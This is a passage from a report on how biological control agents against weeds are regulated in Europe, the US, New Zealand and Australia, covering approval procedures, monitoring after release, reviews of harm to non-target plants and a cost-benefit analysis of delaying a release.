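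Replanting also fails where the river no longer suits native trees. The Service cites a study of 416 tamarisk-control sites, which found that active replanting brought no consistent improvement. Native plants did better beside permanent streams and where there was more rain, less grazing and less salt in the soil. Audubon Southwest's *"Ecological Traps" and the Tamarisk Leaf Beetle* describes tamarisk as a symptom of dams and diversions, and explains that cottonwoods can outcompete it where rivers still have regular spring flows. On many of the flycatcher's rivers, requiring replanting before the beetle's release would therefore have achieved little unless whoever controlled the water had also agreed to change the flow.

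## Europe: the long wait for a first weed release

Europe has supplied many of the insects that other continents release against weeds, including the houndstongue weevil and the insects Australia used on Paterson's curse. But no European Union country officially released a foreign insect against one of its own weeds until 2010, when England, then in the EU, released the knotweed psyllid. Portugal followed in 2015 with a gall wasp.

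### Laws written for other things

EU pesticide law, Regulation 1107/2009, covers fungi, bacteria and viruses as well as chemicals. It does not cover insects, mites or nematodes, which remain under "diverse and fragmented national rules", according to the European Parliament's 2025 resolution *Ensuring faster registration and uptake of biological control agents*. The European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO), the regional plant health body, had reached a similar conclusion from a 2012 questionnaire, which it cites in its *Decision-support scheme for import and release of biological control agents* (2018).

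Fragmented rules cannot fully explain the wait, because under those same rules European growers have widely used predators and parasitic wasps against insect pests. EPPO keeps a list of the common ones. Weed agents face an extra obstacle because they eat plants, and plant health law exists to keep out organisms that do. The United States also treats weed agents as plant pests, but APHIS has a standing permit procedure for them. Europe had no procedure designed for granting exceptions to its prohibition.

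The approval procedure for fungi is clear, but it was designed for products that companies sell. The European Parliament estimates that approving a substance costs between 1.5 and 4 million euros, and that a biological product can take 10 to 15 years to reach the market. A company may recover that money from sales, but a public institute that releases a self-spreading rust fungus has nothing to sell afterwards. Even so, England released a rust against Himalayan balsam, a riverbank weed, in 2014.

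### The psyllid in England

CABI spent five years developing the psyllid for Britain. FarmingUK's *Insect could halt spread of alien weed* reports that CABI tested 87 types of non-target plant, including ornamentals and crops, and found that only a few closely related, non-native knotweeds might serve as hosts.

The release needed permission under both the Plant Health Act 1967, which deals with plant pests, and the Wildlife and Countryside Act 1981, which restricts the release of non-native animals. According to a government press release carried by Wired-Gov, the licensing authority under both Acts was the Food and Environment Research Agency, part of the environment department. The department had also helped to fund the research, along with Network Rail, British Waterways and others that had knotweed on their land. Like APHIS, the department was therefore both promoting biological control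 and judging it.

Each law required its own application. The researchers adapted an EPPO pest-assessment template for the plant health application, while officials used a completely new form for the wildlife licence. Both applications then went through government review, an advisory committee that usually dealt with genetically modified organisms, and outside peer review. A three-month public consultation and advice from the chief scientist followed before the applications reached ministers.

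The consultation closed on 19 October 2009. EPPO records 42 responses in favour of release and 20 against, and a ministerial announcement of approval on 9 March 2010. Phlorum, a consultancy that advises on knotweed, complained that nobody had done a robust cost-benefit analysis. The firm has a commercial interest in knotweed, but its point was reasonable, because host tests can show that an insect is unlikely to do harm without showing that releasing it will bring any benefit.

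The first releases were small. BBC News (2010) reported that the licence covered England and that the insects would go to a handful of isolated sites. The government kept the locations secret, arranged for both the knotweed and nearby non-target plants to be searched for psyllids, and had contingency measures ready in case the insect behaved unexpectedly. According to The Ecologist's *Japanese knotweed*, researchers used three sites in 2010 and eight in all over the following years, in England and Wales. Starting small was sensible because releases can become irreversible, and there is a much better chance of eliminating an insect from three known sites than from a whole country.

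The precautions turned out to matter little because, although some psyllids survived outdoors, they did not build up populations large enough to suppress the knotweed. The insects came from a long-established laboratory colony, which may have left them poorly suited to British conditions. Small numbers of insects put little pressure on neighbouring plants, so finding no damage during monitoring would be weak evidence that a dense population is safe.

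### The gall wasp in Portugal

Long-leaved wattle, *Acacia longifolia*, is an Australian shrub that the Portuguese planted widely in the twentieth century to hold sand dunes in place. It now displaces native dune plants and is spreading inland. The wasp *Trichilogaster acaciaelongifoliae* lays its eggs in the shrub's buds, which swell into galls and produce little or no seed. South Africa released the wasp in 1982 and 1983, and it spread throughout the shrub's range there. At first it reduced seed production by up to 95 per cent.

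Researchers at the University of Coimbra published host-specificity tests in 2011 and applied to the Portuguese authorities to release the agent. When Portugal raised the proposal in the EU's plant health committee, the member states and the European Commission agreed to consult the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food and plant health. EFSA's plant health panel adopted the resulting assessment, *Risk to plant health in the EU territory of the intentional release* (2015), on 19 March 2015. Jeger, Pautasso and colleagues (2016) describe it as EFSA's first assessment of an agent against an invasive plant.

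The panel took its usual method for assessing pests and replaced the word "pest" with "biological control agent". It gave each conclusion a rating and a separate level of uncertainty.

| Question | Rating | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Establishment in the Portuguese dunes | Moderately likely | Medium |
| Natural spread beyond them | Moderately likely | Medium |
| Deliberate spread by people | Moderately likely | Low |
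| Effect on invasive long-leaved wattle | Massive | Medium |
| Effect on trade in the two host wattles | Moderate | Medium |
| Effect on other plants | Minor | Low, with two exceptions |

Establishment was in doubt because the wasp was being moved to the northern hemisphere, and its life cycle had to shift to match the European seasons. Adults have about three days to find buds of the right size. The two exceptions in the last row were *Acacia retinodes*, an ornamental, and *Cytisus striatus*, a broom, which EFSA thought needed further investigation.

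South African experience helped the panel assess the remaining plants. When the wasp was extremely abundant there, it formed galls on two other species, but a South African specialist told the panel that nobody had seen this again after the first population peak. This evidence is more useful than a cage test because it comes from a real release in which the wasp reached high density. Portugal had it only because South Africa had risked releasing the wasp 30 years earlier.

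Under the borrowed method, "massive", the highest rating for damage, described the effect the release was meant to have. The panel also did not weigh good effects against bad ones, so it could not recommend approval or refusal. That decision remained with Portugal, because each EU country regulates the introduction of agents that the EU does not list as pests.

The release could also affect other countries. EFSA considered spread likely where hosts grew close together, as in northern Portugal and Galicia in Spain. Nurseries in France, Greece and Italy grew *Acacia floribunda*, the wasp's other regular host, although the panel thought the nurseries could switch to other wattles. These countries had no veto, but through the plant health committee they could have the risk to their own plants assessed before the release, an opportunity Mexico never had with the cactus moth.

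Portugal released the wasp in 2015. It has since adapted to the northern seasons and established at sites along the coast, where galled branches produce far fewer seeds than ungalled ones. Thinning the existing stands will take much longer, because seeds already in the soil can germinate for many years.

### EPPO's decision-support scheme

EPPO approved its scheme in September 2018, after both releases. EPPO judged that much of the standard pest analysis did not suit biological control agents, partly because it does not cover their benefits. The scheme is a non-binding set of questions for national authorities.

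A short express assessment can clear a low-risk agent quickly. If harm to other species is likely or uncertain, the assessor considers whether the environmental benefits would significantly exceed the harm. The assessor recommends release if they would, recommends against it if they would not, and moves to the full assessment if the answer is uncertain. Classical weed agents always go straight to the full assessment.

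In the full version, the assessor first identifies the agent and defines the area under assessment, which may be part of one country or the whole EPPO region. The next questions, on establishment and spread, cover hosts, climate, competitors, farming practices and whether the agent is highly adaptable. If it is, as the tamarisk leaf beetle proved to be, tests on the original population may stop being a reliable guide, and the authority may need to revise the assessment sooner.

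Twenty questions then cover possible harm, including indirect effects, and five of these apply only to agents that eat plants. Ten more cover benefits, taking into account the damage the target does and the harm from existing control methods such as spraying. The assessor rates overall harm and overall benefit separately on a five-point scale from "minimal" to "massive", then rates the balance between them from "very positive" to "very negative".

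For almost every answer, the assessor also rates the uncertainty as low, medium or high and must explain its source, such as missing data, conflicting results or evidence from a related species. No formula combines the scores, so two careful assessors could reach different conclusions from the same answers, though a reader could see where they disagreed. High uncertainty does not automatically mean refusal. If the evidence does not support a decision, the assessor identifies the research that would help.

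EPPO does not ask separately whether an effect would be irreversible. It expects risk management measures to be relevant mainly during experimental releases, when a contingency plan could still work. EPPO also weighs mainly environmental effects, so its assessment would not have settled a largely financial dispute like the one over Paterson's curse.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

On 25 November 2025 the European Parliament voted by 590 to 28, with 32 abstentions, for faster approval of biological control. Parliament said in its resolution that quicker national procedures for insects and mites could help growers. But it asked only for changes to pesticide law in the short term, and for the Commission to look into a separate biological control law in the longer term.

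Three weeks later, the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would add a definition of "biocontrol substances" to the pesticide regulation. It gives micro-organisms, pheromones and plant extracts as examples. Governments would have to give these substances priority, and could authorise products provisionally before the EU had finished approving the substance. Most approvals would have no expiry date. Because the bill amends a regulation that does not apply to insects or mites, it would not create an approval route for a psyllid or a gall wasp.

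The Commission's proposal could matter for fungi. If one country authorised a product and another failed to decide within 120 days whether to recognise that authorisation, the second country would be taken to have agreed. The Commission's reasoning is that it does not expect such products to pose different levels of risk in different countries. That may be true of a pheromone, but it is a poor assumption for a living fungus that can spread, because the fungus's safety depends partly on which relatives of the target weed grow nearby.

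In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament resolution of 25 November 2025* (2026), the European Commission told Parliament that a separate law should be considered only after the new measures were fully in force and the Commission had evaluated them. National governments agreed their negotiating position on 30 September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* (2026). The bill was still a proposal on 21 October, when PAN Europe, which campaigns against pesticides, criticised the lack of an impact assessment in *Why are right wing politicians afraid of checking the impacts* (2026). Its main objection was that the bill would keep toxic chemicals on the market for longer.

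### Strict rules, or nobody to say yes?

Neither case shows the rejected applications or unusually demanding tests that would be expected if strict safety standards had caused the delay. England's list of test plants was somewhat longer than the American one for the same insect, but ministers announced their decision less than five months after the consultation closed, while the American approval took eight years from the petition. In Portugal, EFSA completed its opinion within about a year of receiving the request. Much of the work in both countries went into deciding how to assess a weed agent at all, as England's new form and EFSA's adapted pest method show.

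The lack of an approval procedure left people in Japan free to release insect-eating insects, but in Europe it hindered releases of weed agents because other laws already restricted plant-eating and non-native animals. An official who was unsure of their authority could leave a proposal undecided without formally refusing it, and the weed would go on spreading.

But two approvals are limited evidence. Both applicants had strong cases: knotweed was costing public bodies a great deal, and the wasp had a 30-year record in South Africa. Researchers with less certain agents may never have applied, either because they expected a strict assessment or because nobody would pay for years of testing without a clear route to a decision. For fungi, the cost and length of pesticide approval probably deter applicants. For insects, the lack of a procedure seems the better explanation, and the 2025 bill does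 not create one. EPPO's scheme now gives governments a common set of questions, but each country still has to decide which authority will answer them and by when.

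## What is required and checked after release

When England licensed the knotweed psyllid in 2010, the government arranged searches for it on neighbouring plants and prepared contingency measures. Approvals in the United States, New Zealand and Australia often require much less. Agencies sometimes publish a detailed monitoring plan without requiring anyone to carry it out, and under ISPM 3 a national authority "may" monitor a release but does not have to.

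### Binding conditions and voluntary plans

The American approval of the same psyllid in 2020 came with a plan of this kind. The researchers who petitioned for the release had written it in 2012, and APHIS attached it to the environmental assessment. But APHIS put no special conditions in the permits, so a permit holder who skipped the surveys would probably not have violated them. APHIS still has some informal leverage because the same researchers will want permits for other insects.

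Regulators have more power before the release than after it. NAPPO says a petition should include contingency plans and a plan for tracking the agent's spread and the density of the agent and the weed. Reviewers can send back a petition without these plans, but they can do little if a researcher releases the insect and then runs out of money to carry them out.

New Zealand's regulator, the EPA, can impose binding conditions only through a conditional release, an option introduced in 2003. According to the Ministry for the Environment, opinion was polarised when the government consulted on conditions in 2002, although researchers and other users of biotechnology generally supported conditions that were reasonable and practicable. Environment Guide's *Conditional Release* lists monitoring, audits, record-keeping, user training and a minimum distance from organisms at risk as possible conditions.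 The EPA can later amend a condition to better serve its purpose, or review it if the condition provides for a review.

*A life sentence or parole* (Whiteman, Barratt and Ridley, 2006) reports that applicants worried such conditions would be burdensome and expensive. The first conditional approval, in 2005, imposed few requirements. It covered an Irish strain of the parasitic wasp *Microctonus aethiopoides*, for use against clover root weevil, a pasture pest that could cost New Zealand up to 300 million dollars a year. The Irish wasps are all female and reproduce without mating. AgResearch, the applicant, wanted a conditional approval so that nobody could use it to import strains that would interbreed with a wasp already in the country. The controls therefore applied to future imports. *Rationale for release of the Irish strain of Microctonus aethiopoides* (Gerard, McNeill and colleagues)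 also describes plans to sample native weevils regularly at the release sites, but as continuing research, not as a condition of the approval.

The EPA imposed much stricter conditions on the samurai wasp in 2018. The wasp attacks the brown marmorated stink bug, a crop pest that had not established in New Zealand, and growers wanted permission in advance in case it did. Scoop's *Enter the Samurai* (2018) sets out the terms:

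- Only the Ministry for Primary Industries and its agents may use the approval.
- They may release the wasp only after someone has detected a stink bug invasion, and only at that location.
- The ministry must first submit a plan that verifies the invasion and explains how it will meet the conditions, and must review and resubmit the plan within three years.
- The approval expires after ten years unless the EPA extends it.

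These duties are easy to enforce because most of them apply before the release. If the ministry has not submitted the plan, it has no permission to release anything. The limit on location is harder to enforce because the wasps can spread beyond the permitted area even if the staff comply.

Conditions are optional in New Zealand, and the EPA attached none when it approved a hoverfly and a beetle for use against invasive wasps in 2021. Scoop's *New Weaponry For The War On Wasps* reports that the agency had found no evidence of either insect attacking other species. The Australian Act of 1984 does not require monitoring.

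### Who does the work

Where the law does not require follow-up, the people who wanted the release usually do it. The National Biocontrol Collective, which funds much of New Zealand's weed programme, has agreed that whichever organisation applies to release an agent is responsible overall for adequate follow-up. Landcare Research's *National Assessment Protocol* sets out minimum standards, with further options for projects that have more money. However, the Collective's arrangement is an agreement among funders, and the EPA cannot enforce it as a condition of a full approval.

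The arrangement also affects what people look for. *Post-Release Monitoring* (Gill 2015), a set of slides by a Canadian government entomologist, gives the basic reason for monitoring as finding out whether the agent works, and puts the search for non-target effects after that. Farmers and councils that paid for an insect want to know whether it is killing the weed. They have less reason to pay someone to inspect an obscure native plant, and the researchers who would inspect it are often the ones who predicted that it was safe.

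### How much monitoring takes place

According to *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, most programmes lack post-release evaluation, so some effects may have gone unobserved, but it is unlikely that most releases could have caused moderate or worse long-term harm without anyone noticing.

Even studies of the target are often weak. Kayri Havens and colleagues reviewed more than 425 published papers for the Chicago Botanic Garden. Fewer than 3 per cent were both designed well enough to detect a decline in the weed and found a measurable effect of the insect, according to the Garden's *How Often Do Biocontrol Agents Get the Job Done?* This figure excludes well-designed studies that found no effect, and it counts papers rather than programmes. South African researchers, who put a large share of their effort into follow-up, published 38 studies that measured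 the plants, covering 23 weeds, in about a decade from 2013.

Good follow-up has to begin before the release. A weed may decline because of drought or grazing rather than the agent, so researchers need to take measurements beforehand at both the release sites and comparable sites without the agent, ideally chosen at random. Once the agent has reached every site, they can no longer make that comparison.

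The share of programmes that have looked for non-target effects is harder to establish than the share that have measured the weed. The best clue comes from New Zealand, where researchers have searched systematically and found non-target attack by eight of 33 insect and mite agents (24 per cent), compared with about 8 per cent of those released worldwide. New Zealand's plants are probably no more vulnerable than those elsewhere, so the lower worldwide figure partly reflects a lack of surveys. *Biological control of weeds in Aotearoa / New Zealand* (2023) describes the damage in all eight reported New Zealand cases as minor.

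### Predictions compared with attacks in the field

*Safety in New Zealand weed biocontrol* (Paynter, Winks and colleagues, 2004) reports the country's first systematic survey of non-target damage by weed biocontrol agents. Of the 20 agents surveyed, 16 appeared to be host-specific. Two, the cinnabar moth and a leaf-mining fly, attacked native plants very lightly, as tests before release had predicted. The tests had not predicted the attacks by the other two, the broom seed beetle and the gorse pod moth. Both fed on relatives of their target weeds, mainly introduced plants that were themselves weedy, and neither threatened a native species.

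A careful test can still fail to predict which plants an agent will use after release, as happened with the broom seed beetle in New Zealand. In choice tests, the beetles laid all their eggs on broom and none on tagasaste, a related introduced shrub. But tagasaste flowers before broom in New Zealand, so beetles that emerge early from hibernation find only tagasaste. When researchers later offered the beetles tagasaste alone in a laboratory no-choice test, they accepted it.

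The laboratory test overstated the risk from the ragwort flea beetle, which is the more usual error. The larvae can develop on a native relative of ragwort if they have nothing else to eat, but surveys after the beetle's release in 1983 found no attack on that plant. The programme was very successful.

In *To release or not to release?*, Paynter looked for a rule to separate the two kinds of case. He collected data on 23 agents released in New Zealand and 38 pairings of an agent with a non-target plant on which it could develop in the laboratory. For each pairing, he divided the agent's performance on the non-target plant by its performance on the weed. If 40 per cent of larvae survived on the non-target plant and 80 per cent on the weed, the score would be 0.5. He then checked whether the agent attacked the non-target plant outdoors, and distinguished temporary spillover near the weed from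 full use, where a population could persist without the weed.

| Laboratory measure | Lowest score with any attack outdoors | Lowest score with full use |
|---|---|---|
| Larval survival, no choice | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Egg-laying, no choice | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Egg-laying, with choice | 0.06 | No significant relationship |
| Egg-laying, with choice, excluding seed-feeders | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Larval survival multiplied by egg-laying, no choice | 0.33 | 0.57 |

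The combined score in the last row assumes that an insect must both lay eggs on a plant and develop there. A plant that scores 0.1 for egg-laying and 0.5 for survival gets a combined score of 0.05, far below the lowest score at which attack occurred. Choice tests did badly because of the seed-feeders, which often emerge when the weed has no seeds.

A threshold of about 0.33 is useful to a regulator because it gives a number for deciding whether some feeding in a cage matters. But any set of data has a lowest score at which attack occurred, and by definition no attack occurred below it. The stronger finding is that attack became more likely as the score rose. Agents released since Paynter calculated the threshold will show whether it holds. He had few examples of full use, and some of his data were poor. His sample also contained no serious attack on a native plant or crop, so it provides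 little evidence about how such attacks arise.

The worldwide record suggests that the choice of test plants matters at least as much as the type of test. About half of known cases of non-target attack were predicted or predictable. In 93.5 per cent of the others, nobody had tested the affected plant before release. Tagasaste was unusual because researchers had tested it and still reached the wrong conclusion.

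There is less evidence on disease agents. Waipara, Barton and colleagues checked plants closely related to the target weeds for disease between 2000 and 2009 (*Safety in New Zealand weed biocontrol*, 2009). Worldwide, pathogens released against weeds had damaged only six non-target species outdoors by 2012, although the same pathogens damaged 107 in indoor tests. This difference is encouraging, but few countries have carried out surveys like New Zealand's.

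### What can be done when surveys find harm

The quickest response is to stop issuing permits and forbid people to move the agent. This can protect places the agent would reach slowly or not at all without help, such as a distant island or the far side of a mountain range. It came too late to contain the tamarisk leaf beetle, and in New Zealand the EPA cannot do it after a full approval.

Eradicating an agent is realistic only while its population is small, as it was when Mexico removed the cactus moth from two islands. A survey that starts three years after release may therefore come too late for eradication.

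After that, the remaining options are ways to protect the harmed species. Two seed-head weevils used against weedy thistles are now damaging Pitcher's thistle, which the US lists as threatened. Conservation staff could protect individual stands or store seed, but would have to keep doing so for as long as the weevils remained. Under the reasoning of the 2017 tamarisk beetle ruling, federal agencies must also carry out a conservation programme for the plant because it is listed.

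Researchers can also release a second agent to attack the first, as they propose to do with a parasitic wasp against the cactus moth. The second agent needs its own host-specificity tests, because it will be as hard to remove as the first if it attacks other species.

### Learning for the next decision

Monitoring that comes too late to undo a release can still improve later decisions. For example, New Zealand released a Moroccan strain of the wasp *Microctonus aethiopoides* in 1982, and entomologists later found it parasitising several groups of native weevils, a much wider range of hosts than expected. There was no evidence that the weevil populations had suffered, but the discovery increased concern about new agents generally.

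AgResearch did not legally need approval to import a European strain of a parasitic wasp to control clover root weevil, because the wasp species was already in the country. It asked the environment minister to close this gap, and in December 2004 the minister designated the wasp a "risk species", which made every other strain a new organism under the Act. Researchers then tested a strain from Ireland on the groups of weevils that the Moroccan strain had attacked. The Irish strain parasitised all but one of the tested species less often than the Moroccan strain did. Gerard and colleagues still expected two native weevils, *Irenimus aequalis* and *Nicaeana cervina*, to act as hosts, which gave them a specific prediction to check after the first release in January 2006.

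Researchers also used the Moroccan wasp to evaluate PRONTI, a method for choosing which insects to test. Barratt, Todd and Malone (2016), in *Selecting non-target species for arthropod biological control agent host range testing*, found that PRONTI gave high ranks to several species the wasp had attacked in the field. Using it before the release might have led to better predictions.

Field records can also spare another country years of testing. New Zealand's application for four insects against purple loosestrife used evidence from the United States and Canada, which had released them in the early 1990s. Landcare Research's *Application to release Sydney golden wattle gall wasp* covers the same wasp that Portugal released in 2015. It argues that New Zealand needed no further tests on native plants because observers in South Africa had seen the wasp attack only the target and one close relative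 since 1982. It omits the temporary galls on other species that EFSA had heard about. The case for release is still strong, but the discrepancy shows why countries need to share original records as well as conclusions.

Measuring the damage a released agent does makes it less likely that another species will suffer in the same way. The lessons come at the expense of the species that was harmed. A native weevil gains nothing from better tests on the next wasp, and the people who value the weevil did not agree to an experiment. But this is not a reason against monitoring, because the agent will do the same damage whether or not anyone measures it.

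The objection is much stronger when a regulator treats future monitoring as a reason to accept weak evidence now. In 2016 the EPA approved the leaf beetle against tutsan although its larvae could develop on native relatives of the weed. The native plants' combined risk scores were well below Paynter's threshold, and researchers planned to monitor the beetle closely to test the prediction. The low scores were a legitimate reason to approve the beetle, but the monitoring would have been a poor one, because if the threshold proved wrong, surveys would detect the damage to native plants only after the beetle had established. A regulator can ask what it would do if a survey found harm, and whether it could act in time. If it has no good answer, it should require the same evidence of safety as it would without monitoring.

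## Whether approval has become too cautious

Many of the researchers who develop agents think that regulators demand too much evidence. They argue that released agents have rarely done serious harm, and that delay does harm because the target weed keeps spreading. They also point out that people blame a regulator for a bad release but seldom for a weed left uncontrolled. In Undark's *Is It Time for a New Era in Invasive Species Control?* (2025), George Heimpel of the University of Minnesota says many people think the pendulum has swung a little too far towards avoiding risk. In *Weighing consequences of action and inaction in invasive insect management*, Abram, Franklin and colleagues argue that such caution is counterproductive unless regulators also weigh the consequences of doing nothing.

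Delaying a release can put a native species at risk of extinction. A gall wasp reached Hawaii in 2005 and killed so many native wiliwili trees that conservationists stored seed in case the species died out. State researchers won approval for a parasitic wasp and released it in 2008. It controlled the pest, and Mark Wright of the University of Hawaii thinks the tree might otherwise be extinct. If the review had taken eight years, as it did for the knotweed psyllid, approval could have come too late to save the tree.

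### Good agents that APHIS might now refuse

*Successes We May Not Have Had* (Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues, 2014), the most detailed version of the complaint, describes five cases in which agents controlled American weeds with little or no known harm, and concludes that APHIS would probably refuse all of them today. One of the agents, a leaf beetle released in 1945 against St John's wort, reduced the weed in California from more than 800,000 hectares to less than 1 per cent of that area. The beetle can develop on native relatives of the weed and attacks one of them outdoors, but that plant has remained common.

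Another was a beetle released in Florida in 2003 against tropical soda apple, a pasture weed related to eggplant. In choice tests it laid an average of 68 eggs on the weed and 0.2 on eggplant, and a few larvae matured on eggplant in the laboratory. Researchers then searched 30 unsprayed eggplant fields in the beetle's native South America and did not find it. By 2014 Florida's eggplant growers had reported no damage.

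The prediction that APHIS would refuse these agents rests largely on its refusal of *Ceratapion basicorne*, a weevil that attacks yellow starthistle. The Technical Advisory Group had recommended release, but APHIS refused because the weevil might harm safflower, an oil crop on which it could develop in no-choice tests. The refusal is hard to defend because the weevil did not attack safflower in five open-field experiments, two of them conducted after the petition, and nobody had recorded it on safflower in the region where both are native.

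The five cases are weaker evidence about the rules in general. Hinz and colleagues chose successful agents that they considered safe, and deliberately left out a thistle weevil that had done serious harm. A fair test would apply today's rules to every past agent and count the disasters prevented as well as the successes lost. Two of the five agents, a mite and a toadflax weevil, had also had little contact with the native plants most at risk, which grow mainly in California. The state had refused the mite and, at first, the weevil. All the researchers worked for organisations that develop agents.

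### How often agents have done serious harm

Two reviews have tried to count every weed agent known to have attacked other plants. One is *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, by Suckling and Sforza (2014). The other is by Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer (2019), in *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?*

| | Suckling and Sforza, 2014 | Hinz and colleagues, 2019 |
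|---|---|---|
| Agents released | 512, to 2012 | 457, to 2008 |
| Agents with any recorded attack | 43 (8.4%) | 60 (13.1%) |
| Agents known or likely to reduce a plant's population | 4 (0.8%) | 2 (0.4%), with the cactus moth discussed separately |

*What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* rates harm on a five-step scale from "minimal" to "massive" and counts it as significant if it is "moderate", the middle step, or worse. Harm is "moderate" when the agent maintains a population on the non-target plant and reduces reproduction across that plant's population. Damage that plants recover from does not count as significant. Of the 140 cases with enough information to rate, 11 were "moderate" or worse, all on cacti or thistles.

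The 2019 review also examined whether attacks lasted. In a third of its 132 cases, more than the researchers had expected, the attack was sustained, meaning that the agent could live on the other plant without the weed. Most of the rest were temporary spillover from dense populations on the weed. No spillover is known to have reduced a plant population, but few studies have checked. In one that did, researchers followed a native relative of houndstongue in Canada for three years and calculated that the houndstongue weevil was pushing only the weed into decline. This weakens the case for the American refusal, although the study did not cover the endangered plants that had worried APHIS.

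Both reviews divide by all the agents released, including those that died out and could not have harmed anything. Schwarzländer, Hinz and colleagues (2018), in *Biological control of weeds*, found that 71 per cent of agents had established somewhere, so the 0.8 per cent would be about 1.1 per cent if only established agents were counted. They also rated 172 agents as having done at least moderate or variable damage to a target weed, roughly 40 for every agent known to have reduced the population of another plant.

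The record has improved. The share of releases that led to any attack on nontarget species fell from 14.8 per cent before 1960 to 5.3 per cent in 1991–2008, and the share of agents causing sustained attack fell from 12 per cent to 1 per cent. According to Undark, *A global review of target impact and direct nontarget effects* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2020) found that about 5 per cent of agents released between 2009 and 2016 had attacked another species, compared with nearly 20 per cent before 1960. The 2009–2016 figure deserves less weight because the 2019 review had excluded releases after 2008 on the ground that too little time had passed for attacks to occur or be published.

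### The thistle weevil

The five success stories do not include *Rhinocyllus conicus*, a European weevil whose larvae eat the seeds in thistle heads. American agencies released it in the late 1960s against introduced thistles on rangeland. Researchers already knew it was not a strict specialist, because they had collected it from four genera of thistle in Europe. They tested only one native North American thistle, and only to see whether adult weevils would feed on it. The main concern at the time was protecting crops.

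The weevil moved onto native thistles. Louda and colleagues described the damage in *Science* in 1997, almost 30 years after the release. Cullen and colleagues report that the paper prompted reviews of past releases as far away as Australia. Other studies have since associated the weevil with the decline of Platte thistle, a sparse native species. Population models predict that the weevil will hasten the extinction of the threatened Pitcher's thistle. Native picture-wing flies that depend on the same seeds have declined too.

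Practitioners reply, correctly, that nobody would approve this weevil today. The Endangered Species Act dates from 1973, and researchers now routinely test native relatives of the target weed. But testing native plants did not prevent a similar mistake with a second seed-head weevil, *Larinus carlinae*. It had reached the United States by accident, and land managers were already spreading it. Canadian researchers tested it on five native thistles, concluded that it was unlikely to attack native species, and released it in 1990. It has since attacked several native species, including Pitcher's thistle.

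In Australia, *Rhinocyllus* and two other insects reduced nodding thistle's seed production by 81 per cent, according to Cullen and colleagues, and the programme returned 6.9 dollars for every dollar spent.

### Harm that the counts miss

Neither headline figure includes indirect effects. Suckling and Sforza assessed these separately and found four possible cases of moderate or greater harm, but treated two as hypothetical. They put the tamarisk beetle's effect on the willow flycatcher in that group because they had found no published evidence that defoliation made nests fail. The nesting records from St George now provide some evidence that it does. Another of the four cases involved the celebrated St John's wort beetle. Where it cleared the weed, other weeds often became worse, including yellow starthistle, the target of the weevil that APHIS refused.

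Both reviews also exclude agents released against animals, which include some of the worst cases. The rosy wolfsnail, a predator introduced to Hawaii in the 1950s, drove some native snails to extinction. *Benefits and Risks of Native and Exotic Biological Control Agents*, a 2026 review of 1,099 natural enemies used in Latin America and the Caribbean, found serious side effects from only one. But it relied on secondary sources, and it says that smaller effects probably often went unnoticed.

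Some harm from weed agents has probably gone unrecorded too, because monitoring has been sparse. In New Zealand, where researchers have searched systematically, the share of agents with recorded attacks is nearly twice the 13.1 per cent that the 2019 review found worldwide. If serious harm were under-recorded to the same extent, it would involve only about 1.5 per cent of the agents released, or 2 per cent of those that established. The practitioners' claim that serious direct harm from weed agents is rare therefore seems sound.

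A low rate of harm among approved agents does not show that the rules are too strict, because strict review could produce that low rate by keeping harmful agents out. Hinz and colleagues attribute the improvement since 1960 to better testing, stricter import rules or both, and their data cannot separate the two. To find out how many harmless agents strict review has also kept out, researchers would need field records for the agents that regulators refused. Such records usually exist only if another country releases the same insect.

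### What delay costs

The best evidence on benefits comes from Australia, where weed programmes have returned an average of 23 dollars for every dollar spent, or 12 dollars if the prickly pear programme is excluded. A few successes account for most of the total. In Cullen and colleagues' list of the ten programmes with the best ratios, prickly pear, skeleton weed and Paterson's curse provide more than 90 per cent of the net value. Only 48 per cent of all programmes returned any economic benefit. The average is therefore a poor guide to what the next agent will return. But nobody can reliably identify the successful agents in advance, so a slow approval system delays them along with the failures.

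These ratios leave out most environmental effects, both good and bad. Some benefits occur far from the treated field. *Biological control of an agricultural pest protects tropical forests* describes how an invasive crop pest led to substantial forest loss, which a parasitic wasp helped to limit.

A calculation with invented numbers shows when another year of testing is worth the delay. Suppose a safe agent would bring a benefit *B* of $10 million a year. The agent has a probability *p* of 4 per cent of being harmful, in which case it would do net damage of $25 million a year for ever. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, that damage is equivalent to a single loss *H* of $500 million today. Another year of tests would catch three-quarters of harmful agents, reducing the probability of releasing one to *q*, or 1 per cent.

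The tests avoid an expected loss of 3 per cent of $500 million, which is $15 million. They cost a year's benefit in the 96 per cent of cases in which the agent is safe, which is $9.6 million. Waiting pays. Ignoring the price of the tests and the small gain from postponing any harm, the rule is that waiting pays when:

(*p* − *q*) × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

Changing one assumption at a time can reverse the answer.

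| Assumption | Expected harm avoided | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | $15 million | $9.6 million | Test |
| People could remove a harmful agent after two years | $1.5 million | $9.6 million | Release |
| The weed does $20 million of lasting damage during the year | $15 million | $28.8 million | Release |
| The tests also reject 5 per cent of safe agents | $15 million | $18.7 million | Release |
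| The application waits in a queue and nobody runs new tests | $0 | $9.6 million | Release |

If people could remove the agent, the regulator could release it, watch what happened and end the harm after two years at a cost of about $50 million. Because a release is irreversible, it can justify a delay that would otherwise be wasteful. But the weed's damage may also be permanent. If the wiliwili had died out while officials were reviewing the parasitic wasp, approving the wasp later could not have brought the tree back.

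Wrongly rejecting a safe agent is much worse than delaying it, because the benefit is lost every year. At the same discount rate, a safe agent in this example is worth $200 million, so even a 5 per cent false-alarm rate cancels the advantage of testing. If the yellow starthistle refusal was a mistake, it was this kind of mistake.

A second year of tests would usually achieve less than the first. If it caught half of the remaining harmful agents, it would prevent about $2.5 million of expected harm but cost nearly $10 million.

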